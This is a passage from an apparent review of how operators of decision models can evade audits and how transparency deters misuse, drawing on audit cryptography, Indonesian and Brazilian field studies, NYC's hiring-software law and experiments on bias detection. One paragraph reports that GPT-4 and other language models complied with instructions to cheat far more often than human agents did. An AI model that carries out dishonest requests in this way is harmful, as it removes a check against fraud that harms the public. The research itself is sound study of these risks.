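Yan and Zhang's framework also assumes that the operator answers the audit queries with its real model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its example is the Meta Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, repeatedly run the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators therefore saw far fewer scam advertisements than Meta's users did.

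An operator that knows which cases the auditor will check needs to falsify very few answers. The minimum is the part of the gap between the two groups that it wants to hide, multiplied by the size of the smaller group in the audit. To hide a gap of 0.01 in an audit of 400 people, split evenly, the operator has to change only two answers (0.01 × 200).

The auditor can include "canaries", cases whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the operator changes the answer to a canary, the auditor detects the change. But if the operator falsifies two of 400 answers, five canaries would expose it only about 2.5% of the time, even if the operator could not tell which cases were canaries.

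Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose making the operator falsify many more answers by hiding which cases count. Their audit works like this:

1. The operator and auditor agree on a large set of cases.
2. The operator runs its model on all of them and locks in the answers.
3. The auditor fetches the answers to a random selection, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.
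4. The auditor calculates the gap from that selection.

The operator doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, so it has to falsify answers throughout the large set to be confident of passing. The table shows the calculated results for an operator that wants to hide half of its gap from an auditor with 50 canaries.

| Data and groups compared | False answers needed: ordinary audit | False answers needed: hidden selection | Chance of detection: ordinary audit | Chance of detection: hidden selection |
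|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The operator needs about four times as many false answers but spreads them over twice as many cases, so each canary is only twice as likely to expose the operator. In the social media data, the smaller group made up 8% of the cases and the gap was tiny. The operator could hide half the gap with so few changes that either method would almost certainly miss them. The method also does not show how the model treats people unlike those in the agreed set.

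This protection works for any type of model, so an operator with a complex model could submit to it too. A simple model would still give the auditor an extra check, because false answers about it may contradict each other. Suppose the detention agency says that its score detains someone with no fixed address, but releases someone with no fixed address and an open criminal charge. A very flexible model could produce both answers, but a table that only adds points could not, so an auditor checking such a table would know that at least one answer was false.

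According to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), defences against manipulation generally assume that the operator is the adversary and the auditor is honest. The paper proposes a defence against an operator that colludes with an auditor. Several auditors report over many rounds, so the honest ones can compare each new report with the same auditor's earlier ones. This might help where a government agency and its auditor answer to the same minister, but it requires several auditors, and presumably most of them must be independent.

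### What more access would add

An auditor who can see a program's code as well as its outputs can choose better tests. Kroll and colleagues explain that if the code shows that the program treats a whole class of inputs identically, the auditor can test one of them and infer the results for the others. An auditor who can only query the program can't be certain about any untested input, even if it differs only slightly from one they have tested.

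Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, set out what auditors can detect at four levels of access. They consider two ways a developer might rig a model without noticeably reducing its accuracy. The developer could edit a finished model by hand, or train many reasonable models and keep the one that gives the answer it wants. Each row of the table adds to the access in the row above.

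| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can establish | Rigging it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | What the developer claims to have done | Hand edits and selective choice of model |
| Ability to submit queries | How the model answers the cases tried | Hand edits and selective choice of model |
| Training data and code | Whether the code and data really produce this model | Selective choice of model |
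| A search plan registered in advance | Whether the model came from the search the developer had announced | Neither of these two |

The table assumes that developers will describe their work vaguely but will not lie, because they could face severe penalties if caught. Documentation is much weaker evidence where nobody punishes false statements. Documentation may also include post-hoc explanations, which can misrepresent how a model reaches its decisions.

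An auditor with the training data and code can detect hand edits by repeating the training and comparing the result with the model it received. This check cannot detect whether the developer selectively chose that model from several equally accurate ones, because the chosen model did come from the disclosed code and data. Equally accurate models often disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity, so the developer's choice can reverse the decision about a person without leaving any sign in the disclosed code. Even with full access, an auditor cannot rule out hidden behaviour in some complex models.

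A small points table leaves less room for either kind of rigging. An official who changes the points for having no fixed address changes them for everyone without one, and can't single out Marta unless her combination of answers is unique. But someone still chose the items and points, and a reader of the finished table can't tell how many other versions the agency tried first.

Current law seldom gives auditors the access they would need. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields such as insurance, hiring, credit, forensic DNA analysis, banking and scientific publishing. Every field required some documentation. In most fields, a regulator or court could ask to test the model and could request or order the release of training data or code. No field required developers to register their search for a model in advance,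 though some researchers do so voluntarily.

An Idaho law on bail and sentencing tools is the only entry on the list that guarantees access to both the model and its training data. Three US federal policies on government AI provide only for the agency's own review, which is of little use if the agency itself is misusing the system. In five of the 11 court cases, all about software for analysing DNA, access extended to source code. In another five it was limited to documentation, and in one it allowed testing by query. A right to request code helps only if someone already has enough suspicion, money and legal standing to make the request.

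Chou and colleagues recommend different remedies for different uses. For a single analysis, such as an expert's report in a court case, they recommend that the analyst register the whole plan in advance, including which models to try and how to choose between them. This takes little work when there is only one analysis to plan, and US regulators already require it for the statistics in drug trials. A registered plan can still be biased. An employer that wants to hire fewer women could announce beforehand that it will predict punctuality, and then follow its plan exactly.

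A company that updates its model every few weeks can't register everything in advance, because even its aims may change. Chou and colleagues propose that it keep a dated copy of each version, so that a court or regulator can judge a disputed decision by the model that made it. If Marta challenged her detention six months later, the agency could not defend itself with a new score designed to justify holding her. The copies would also give investigators the snapshots that Kleinberg and colleagues feared would be missing for systems that are retrained often.

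The third remedy is to judge models by several measures instead of one, which leaves fewer acceptable models to choose from. Chou and colleagues tested this by adding three measures of accuracy and a check for differences between groups. On the COMPAS data, the share of defendants whose result a developer could reverse by choosing another acceptable model fell from 38% to 23%, a useful but partial reduction.

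### Proving that the inspected model is the one in use

Dated copies and registered plans do not establish the second condition, that the disclosed procedure is the one that runs. Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptography to let outsiders confirm that an operator had fixed its rule before knowing whom it would affect, and had applied the same rule to everyone, even if part of the rule had to remain secret.

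The basic tool is a commitment. The operator puts its model and a random number through a mathematical function and publishes the result, a short string of characters. The string reveals nothing about the model, and the operator cannot in practice find a different model that matches it. If the operator later hands over the model and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether it gives the same string.

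To check a model without opening the envelope, the operator needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe how the two tools fit together, using the example of an insurance company that wants to keep its claims model secret:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its model.
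2. It proves to an auditor that the model behind the commitment meets a standard, such as a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups.
3. When a customer makes a claim, the company sends the decision with a proof that the committed model produced it from that customer's data.

If the company secretly switched models after the audit, it could not produce a valid proof for the customer. Yan and Zhang's lender, by contrast, can change its model after the audit. Luck and colleagues warn, however, that a model that passes on test data its developer already knew may do worse on new cases.

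Proofs about large models used to take too long to be practical, but have become faster. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that proves a model's fairness from its parameters and summary information about the inputs, while keeping the model secret. The system took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. A model that size is more than large enough for most credit or benefits scores, though large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

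These methods weaken one argument for simple public rules, because an operator can now prove that it uses a particular model without simplifying or publishing it. A published points table is still much easier to check. Marta can add up her own points, but to check a zero-knowledge proof she would need software and a reason to trust whoever wrote it. The operator also has to agree to build the proof system, which it is unlikely to do if it has something to hide.

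A valid proof also doesn't show whether the data were true or whether anyone followed the result. If an officer falsely ticks "no relative or sponsor in the area", the agency can still prove that the committed score gives Marta five points with that box ticked. The proof is also valid if the officer enters everything correctly but then overrides the recommendation to release her.

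## Experiments and field studies on deterrence

Deterred misuse leaves no record, so nobody can count it. Researchers can only compare people who face some restraint with similar people who don't, preferably after assigning them at random. Several experiments have done this for two restraints that readable rules might create, the discomfort of spelling out a dishonest instruction and the expectation of being inspected. None involved an agency that published its scoring rule, so they are only indirect evidence on whether transparency deters misuse.

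### Spelling out a dishonest rule

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. They used a standard test of honesty in which participants see ten die rolls and report each result, earning as many cents as the number they report. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. In earlier research, behaviour in this test predicted fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive selling.

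Study 1 randomly assigned 597 people to one of four ways of reporting die rolls. The first group reported the rolls themselves. The second wrote rules for a program, entering the number it should report for each face of the die. The third trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports: one that was honest, one that sometimes cheated, and one that always reported a six. The fourth set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Study 2, with 801 people, let those in the three machine groups report for themselves if they preferred. About half used the program, and the machine results for Study 2 cover only them.

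| How participants reported | Honest participants, approximate | 95% confidence interval, Study 1 | 95% confidence interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| By writing a rule for each number | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| By choosing training examples | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Among the people who used a machine, those who had to write the rules cheated least. To get ten sixes, they had to enter "six" next to a die showing one, which is clearly lying. People who used the dial could ask for profit and let the program misreport the rolls.

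Even so, about 25% cheated through written rules, compared with 5% of those who reported in person, a difference the researchers had not expected. This suggests that an agency's staff may feel less free to cheat if a points table replaces a machine-learning model, but freer if it replaces officers who decided every case themselves.

Part of the difference between the machine groups may come from how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so someone who set the dial at random would be classed as honest 14% of the time, about the rate in the experiment. But random choice can't explain the whole result, because between a third and a half of participants with the dial cheated to the fullest extent, according to the Max Planck Society's research summary, *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues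 analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral cost of cheating. People like to think of themselves as honest, and a vague instruction lets them profit without explicitly telling the machine to lie. If they are right, conscience is the deterrent. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt and how much they feared punishment, and found no clear pattern in the answers.

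In Study 3, the researchers asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. By the writers' own account, 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, about the same as with written rules. Independent human raters put the figure at 40%, still far below the rate with the dial. This difference complicates the explanation, because ordinary language also allows plenty of vagueness. Perhaps people are uncomfortable writing a dishonest request even when the wording is loose. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

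When these instructions asked for full cheating, only 42% of the human agents complied, even though they earned a bonus for doing as they were told. The language model GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. Three other models, all from 2024, also mostly complied, and the most effective remedy was to add a sentence to each user's instructions explicitly forbidding false reports. Newer models may behave differently, but the result suggests that automation can remove a safeguard. The director of the invented detention agency needs officers to enter false data or override releases, and a program that takes over their work may not refuse or tell a journalist, as some officers might.

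Study 4 repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. When asked to declare nothing, 61% of machine agents and 26% of human agents complied. About 35% of each group declared everything; the groups differed because most of the other human agents declared part of the income. This study confirms that machines comply more readily, but it did not compare written rules with training examples or a dial, so the support for readable rules still comes from the first two studies.

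An operator may also avoid giving a dishonest instruction by choosing a product that already does what it wants. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how various agents had reported die rolls and let them choose one. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Similarly, an agency that wants to detain many people could buy a risk score that leads to many detentions, without writing down its aim.

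Two papers discuss these findings without repeating the experiments. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) presents them alongside research in which delegating to artificial agents encouraged people to cooperate, so delegation does not always make behaviour worse. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a different mechanism, in which a moral AI agent changes the actions available to people and therefore how others respond to them.

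The experiments support the modest claim that people hesitate to write down a dishonest rule. Participants acted alone and had at most 25 cents at stake. An official who believes harsh detention protects the public may feel no discomfort about writing a harsh rule, and one with a promotion at stake may overcome that discomfort. The experiments also did not vary whether anyone else would read the instructions, so they did not test the effect of publishing them.

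### Certain audits and open meetings in Indonesia

Field experiments on corruption come closer to testing fear of exposure. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. Every village already had a form of transparency, since the team building the road had to explain its spending at open meetings and received the next instalment only if those attending approved its account.

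Olken tested outside audits and greater public scrutiny, assigning each by a separate random draw, so many villages had both. Normally a village had about a 4% chance of a visit from the government audit agency. In the audit group, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud to the village. About two thirds of all the villages received 300 or 500 written invitations to the meetings on spending. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head could otherwise invite only supporters. Some invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and a member of the research team read out a summary of the replies.

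To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. The table shows the approximate share of road spending that was missing without the measure and then with it.

| Measure | Main items in the road | Materials only | Unskilled labour only |
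|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit instead of a 4% chance | 27.7% → 19.2% | 24.0% → 16.2% | 31.2% → 23.1% |
| Extra invitations | 25.2% → 23.0% | 20.9% → 22.1% | 36.9% → 18.0% |
| Extra invitations and comment forms | 25.2% → 22.8% | 20.9% → 18.0% | 36.9% → 26.7% |

Making an audit certain reduced missing money by about eight percentage points, or nearly a third. For the road alone, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if audits had no effect. The evidence is stronger when Olken includes related works such as culverts and retaining walls, where the missing share fell from 29.1% to 19.9%. The estimated levels of missing money are less reliable than the differences, because they depend on how much material a builder loses without stealing any. Olken estimated this loss by building four short test roads.

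Most of the reduction in theft seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction, and others only afterwards, when the engineers had already taken their measurements. Theft was no higher in the villages that auditors had not yet visited. This is direct evidence of deterrence, since officials behaved better before anyone had inspected them.

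Public scrutiny had a much weaker effect. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting. But only about 3% of all meetings resulted in serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back. Neither the invitations nor the forms produced a statistically significant fall in missing money overall.

The exception was wages. Invitations roughly halved the missing labour money but had no measurable effect on missing materials. Olken suspects that motive explains the difference, because villagers seemed to know more about materials than about wages. A labourer who exposes stolen wages may get his own pay back, but everyone shares the benefit of a thicker road, so each villager can leave it to someone else to challenge missing materials. Readers of a published score may behave the same way. Marta has good reason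 to check her own points, but little reason to spend a week looking for a pattern across 1,000 other detainees.

Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money was missing, probably because being audited did not guarantee punishment. Auditors found a problem in 90% of villages, but it was usually procedural, such as a missing receipt, and could not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and losing an election was a more realistic threat. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that audits reduced the missing share to about 6%.

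The remaining thefts also show where officials expected scrutiny. Villages reported prices almost exactly but inflated quantities. The price of a truckload of sand is easy to check, while few people can tell how much sand lies under a finished road. Audits also made relatives of the project's head 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road; the average for all households surveyed was 30%. Auditors did not check who got the jobs. Olken offers the increase as suggestive evidence that officials moved to another kind of corruption, but allows that they may have hired relatives to do better work. If inspectors check only an agency's scoring rule, its officials might similarly turn to overriding the scores.

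### Random audits and court cases in Brazil

Brazil has used audits on a larger scale and for longer. In 2003 the federal comptroller began choosing municipalities by public lottery. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks in each municipality to check its accounts and visit projects, and the comptroller publishes the report online and sends it to prosecutors and the police. A mayor's municipality had about a 1.3% chance of selection in any one lottery, but over a full term the chance ranged by state from 8.6% in Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro.

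In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared municipalities selected in the same audit lottery, for each lottery between July 2006 and March 2013. Some had been audited before, and others were undergoing their first audit. The earlier audits were also assigned by chance, so other differences between the two groups should have been small.

Auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in municipalities that had been audited before. They did not find significantly less mismanagement, such as badly completed forms or poorly stored food. Audits therefore seem to have changed deliberate choices without making administrations more competent, as one would expect of deterrence. However, Avis and colleagues counted what auditors found, whereas Olken's engineers measured the roads independently, so the figures could look much the same if audits had taught mayors to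 hide corruption better. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it.

The researchers argue that audits reduce corruption by changing what mayors expect to happen to them. Previously audited municipalities were about 20% more likely to see a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction for corruption. In the researchers' model of mayors' decisions, fear of legal costs accounted for 72% of the fall in corruption. In Java, where prosecutions were rare, audits worked best when an election was near and officials had reason to fear losing it.

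Mayors also learned from audits of neighbouring municipalities. An audit next door reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with an AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television, but had no measurable effect where there was no local media. Avis and colleagues repeat a political blog's account that witnesses saw the mayor of São Bento leave in a small aeroplane after the radio announced a neighbouring mayor's arrest.

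Publicity helped here because it spread news of real inspections and arrests. Avis and colleagues used their model to simulate giving every municipality information about its neighbours' audits, and the predicted effect was modest. Some mayors would learn that audits were more common than they had thought, and others that they were less common. The model predicted that raising the probability of an audit by 10% would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among those in their second and last consecutive term.

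Avis and colleagues also describe studies that test this more directly. In May 2009, Brazil's comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. Zamboni and Litschig found that the announcement reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but the effect had faded by later rounds of audits. One difference is that Brazilian mayors could not predict when they would be audited.

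The best evidence for publishing information comes from Buenos Aires, where the prices that public hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 15% after the government began circulating price comparisons. This happened during a crackdown on corruption, so the hospitals had reason to expect that someone would act if they appeared to be overpaying. Prices of identical goods are also unusually easy to compare.

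### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure without a credible penalty can make behaviour worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers who gain when their clients make a particular choice. Many professions require such advisers to disclose their interest so that clients can allow for it. In the experiments, clients did not discount the advice enough. Advisers who had disclosed their interest could also give more biased advice, partly because they felt the warning gave them moral permission and partly to offset the discount they expected. Clients could then end up worse off than without disclosure.

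The same researchers examined these two motives further in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Later findings differ on how general the problem is. Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) reports that some experiments found disclosure harmful, while others suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker doubt that the favourable results apply to medicine, because those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose, whereas a doctor with a financial interest may sincerely believe in the treatment. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers with a reputation to protect told clients about the value of jars of coins. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can worsen a conflict of interest, and may be unnecessary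 when advisers compete for clients.

An adviser's financial interest is different from a scoring rule, so the result may not carry over directly. It is most relevant to general notices, such as a statement that software will help assess applicants. Like a disclosed commission, such a notice gives people a reason to distrust the outcome but no way to judge how much to distrust it, and the company may feel that posting the notice fulfils its duty. A published points table, by contrast, gives people something definite to check.

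### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has tried requiring disclosure about decision procedures themselves. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated tools in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

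The audit reports an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. By a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 doesn't violate it, though the employer could still face a case under other laws.

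*Null Compliance* (2024) measured how much information this produced. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Eleven employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

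Nobody can say how many of the others broke the law. The law applies only if the tool's score is the sole factor, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human conclusion. Each employer decides whether its tool meets that test, so two companies using identical software could reach different answers. An employer with no report might use no such tool, think its tool exempt, or have hidden the report where the students didn't look. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

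The results in the published reports were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8. Some auditors' clients paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer posted a report with low ratios and later took it down, though the researchers could not establish why.

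Employers have a financial reason to publish only good results. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, whereas a bad ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. An employer with a biased tool may therefore face a higher expected penalty for publishing than for staying silent, so the law may deter disclosure by the employers whose tools most need scrutiny.

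The New York law did change some behaviour. One company told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. That might have protected applicants from a biased tool, or it might have exposed them to biased recruiters, whose decisions no law requires anyone to audit in this way.

Even a published audit may rest on limited access. According to *Null Compliance*, most employers rent their tools, and typically neither they nor their auditors can examine the vendor's system and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. An employer may also exclude some past data, such as data from a particular period, if it discloses the exclusion.

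New York differs from the Indonesian and Brazilian programmes mainly in how an inspection starts. In those programmes, auditors went to places chosen by random draw, and an official could not declare a village or town exempt. New York relied on complaints, although applicants often don't know that a tool has assessed them. When *Null Compliance* appeared, its researchers knew of no complaints to the department.

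A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, covered the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, state auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's checks on employers. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state team reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 potential violations, while the city had found one. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Because inspectors relied on disclosure to know whom to inspect, employers that disclosed nothing were the least likely to attract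 attention.

The city agreed to adopt most of the state's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper expected stricter enforcement to follow. But an August 2026 Washington Legal Foundation briefing still presented the December audit as the main development under the law. It also describes a different approach in Illinois, where amendments that took effect in January 2026 require notice and prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions.

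New York City has a similar problem with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. A city spokesman pointed out that the annual inventory published in March listed a record number of tools, but nobody can tell from that number how many the agencies left out.

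## Experiments on whether people spot a flawed or biased model

Disclosure exposes misuse only if someone who sees the procedure notices what is wrong with it (the third of the five conditions). Researchers can test this by giving people a model with a known fault and measuring how many notice it or correct for it. People generally recognise a bias that is explicit in the model, but they often miss faults they would have to work out for themselves.

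### Clear models and large mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats and the same predictions. The "clear" groups also saw the formula behind the predictions, while the "black-box" groups did not. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two inputs or eight. The two-input formula was

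price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula explained 82% of the variation in prices, but it does not include the number of bedrooms, so it overprices flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms. It priced one real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms at $1,190,000, but the flat sold for $649,000. The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,516,000. Anyone who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a much lower price.

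People who saw the clear two-input formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, their advantage was about 0.9 standard deviations, a measure of how much participants typically differ. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. But in three of the four experiments, people who saw the formula corrected its mistake on the three-bathroom flat less than people who saw only the prediction. The table shows the size of this difference, calculated from the published test statistics.

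| Experiment | Participants | Distinctive feature | How much less the clear groups corrected the mistake (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated each price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer had to guess the model's prediction | 0.37 |
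| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

These effects are small to moderate, and the results for the less unusual flat with two bathrooms were mixed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the difference to information overload, since people who have to take in a formula may pay less attention to the flat itself. That would explain why the difference disappeared when people had already priced the flat on their own or saw a prompt to look at the bedrooms and bathrooms. The group that saw the clear formula with eight inputs had the most to read, and it was also the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing ordinary flats.

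In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price, which the researchers thought might also explain the difference. Those who understood the formula had just written down its inflated figure and may have stayed close to it. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the difference remained, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a more recent experiment with 280 people, found no significant difference in accuracy between people who could see inside a model and people who couldn't, though those who could did slightly better. The experiment measured average accuracy, and people could do slightly better on average while still missing an occasional large mistake.

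Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found the fault in their own model by reading its formula, which plainly overvalued extra bathrooms. They chose the odd flats because of this fault, and they note that it would have been harder to discover in a black box. Seeing the formula helped people who were looking for a fault but hindered people who were using it to price flats. An officer who scores detainees all day is in much the same position as the participants, while a journalist studying the points table is more like the researchers. The experiments are therefore better evidence against relying on staff to catch a bad rule than against publishing the rule.

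### True details that distract from a bias

An operator could also overload its readers on purpose. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted who would pass the bar exam, which US lawyers must take to practise. Its only rule was that black men would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

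The researchers asked 83 people to judge eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed it. A second group also saw figures on the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other details, and short profiles of three similar candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but none of it stated the rule, and the charts gave the impression that grades mattered. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every black man would fail.

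People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than people who saw the least detail did. In the least-detail group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody in any group worked out the rule.

If the researchers had printed the rule, presumably almost everyone would have seen the bias at once. The experiment therefore supports disclosing the rule itself, and shows that other information about a model may reveal little. A law that requires "information about the system" but not the rule would let an operator comply truthfully and still hide what it was doing.

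A better display can help people notice bias when the bias is visible in the model. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, surveyed 818 people about a loan model that used sex as one of its five inputs. Some participants inferred the effect of each input from graphs, while others saw it stated. Stating the effects improved understanding and increased the bias people perceived by 0.22 standard deviations. Across the displays tested, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less, mainly because they saw more bias in it.

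### Bias through a proxy feature

An operator trying to hide sex discrimination would avoid using sex openly, but could use a proxy feature such as attendance at a women's college. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared direct bias with proxy bias in an experiment where 350 people judged whether loan applicants would repay on time.

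The researchers started with real loan records and gave each applicant an invented sex, so that men appeared to repay on time more often than women. They trained some models on sex and others on the applicant's university, which was also invented and was sometimes a women's college. Each participant saw predictions from one kind of model. Some also saw a chart explaining how strongly each input had pushed the prediction up or down. The charts used the models' real weights, so unlike some post-hoc explanations, they did not misrepresent the models.

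Participants judged ten applicants and rated how fair the model was to each gender on a five-point scale. They then learned that it had predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and judged ten more applicants. Some participants in the university version also learned which colleges were associated with women. The researchers measured the fairness of participants' own decisions by dividing the share of women accepted by the share of men accepted, a ratio like the one in New York's audits. The model's ratio was about 0.67.

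| Comparison | Measure | Model uses sex | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation instead of none | Rating of the model's fairness | −0.89 | No significant change |
| Explanation instead of none | Ratio in people's own decisions | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| After learning of the bias, with explanations | Rating of the model's fairness | No significant change | −0.43 |
| After learning of the bias, with explanations | Ratio in people's own decisions | No significant change | +0.10 |
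| After also learning which colleges were linked to women, with explanations | Rating of the model's fairness | Not tested | −0.66 |
| After also learning which colleges were linked to women, with explanations | Ratio in people's own decisions | Not tested | +0.16 |

Explanations helped participants see that the model was unfair when sex appeared on the chart, but not when the bias came through the university. In both versions, the explanations also made participants' own decisions less fair. The share of women they accepted fell by 13 percentage points in the sex version and 7 in the university version, while the share of men did not change significantly.

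Surprisingly, people who had noticed the bias still followed it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an explanation can help people rationalise a prediction instead of challenging it. Some participants wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", apparently because the chart counted the college against her. Another, who knew about the bias, wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". Even so, people's decisions were fairer on average than the model's predictions.

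Disclosing the bias and the link to women's colleges helped people who had explanations, but did little more than undo the harm the explanations had caused. People with both explanations and full disclosure did not make significantly fairer decisions than people with neither. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because every participant learned something about bias between the two rounds. There was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved anyway, through practice or because the researchers had just asked them about fairness.

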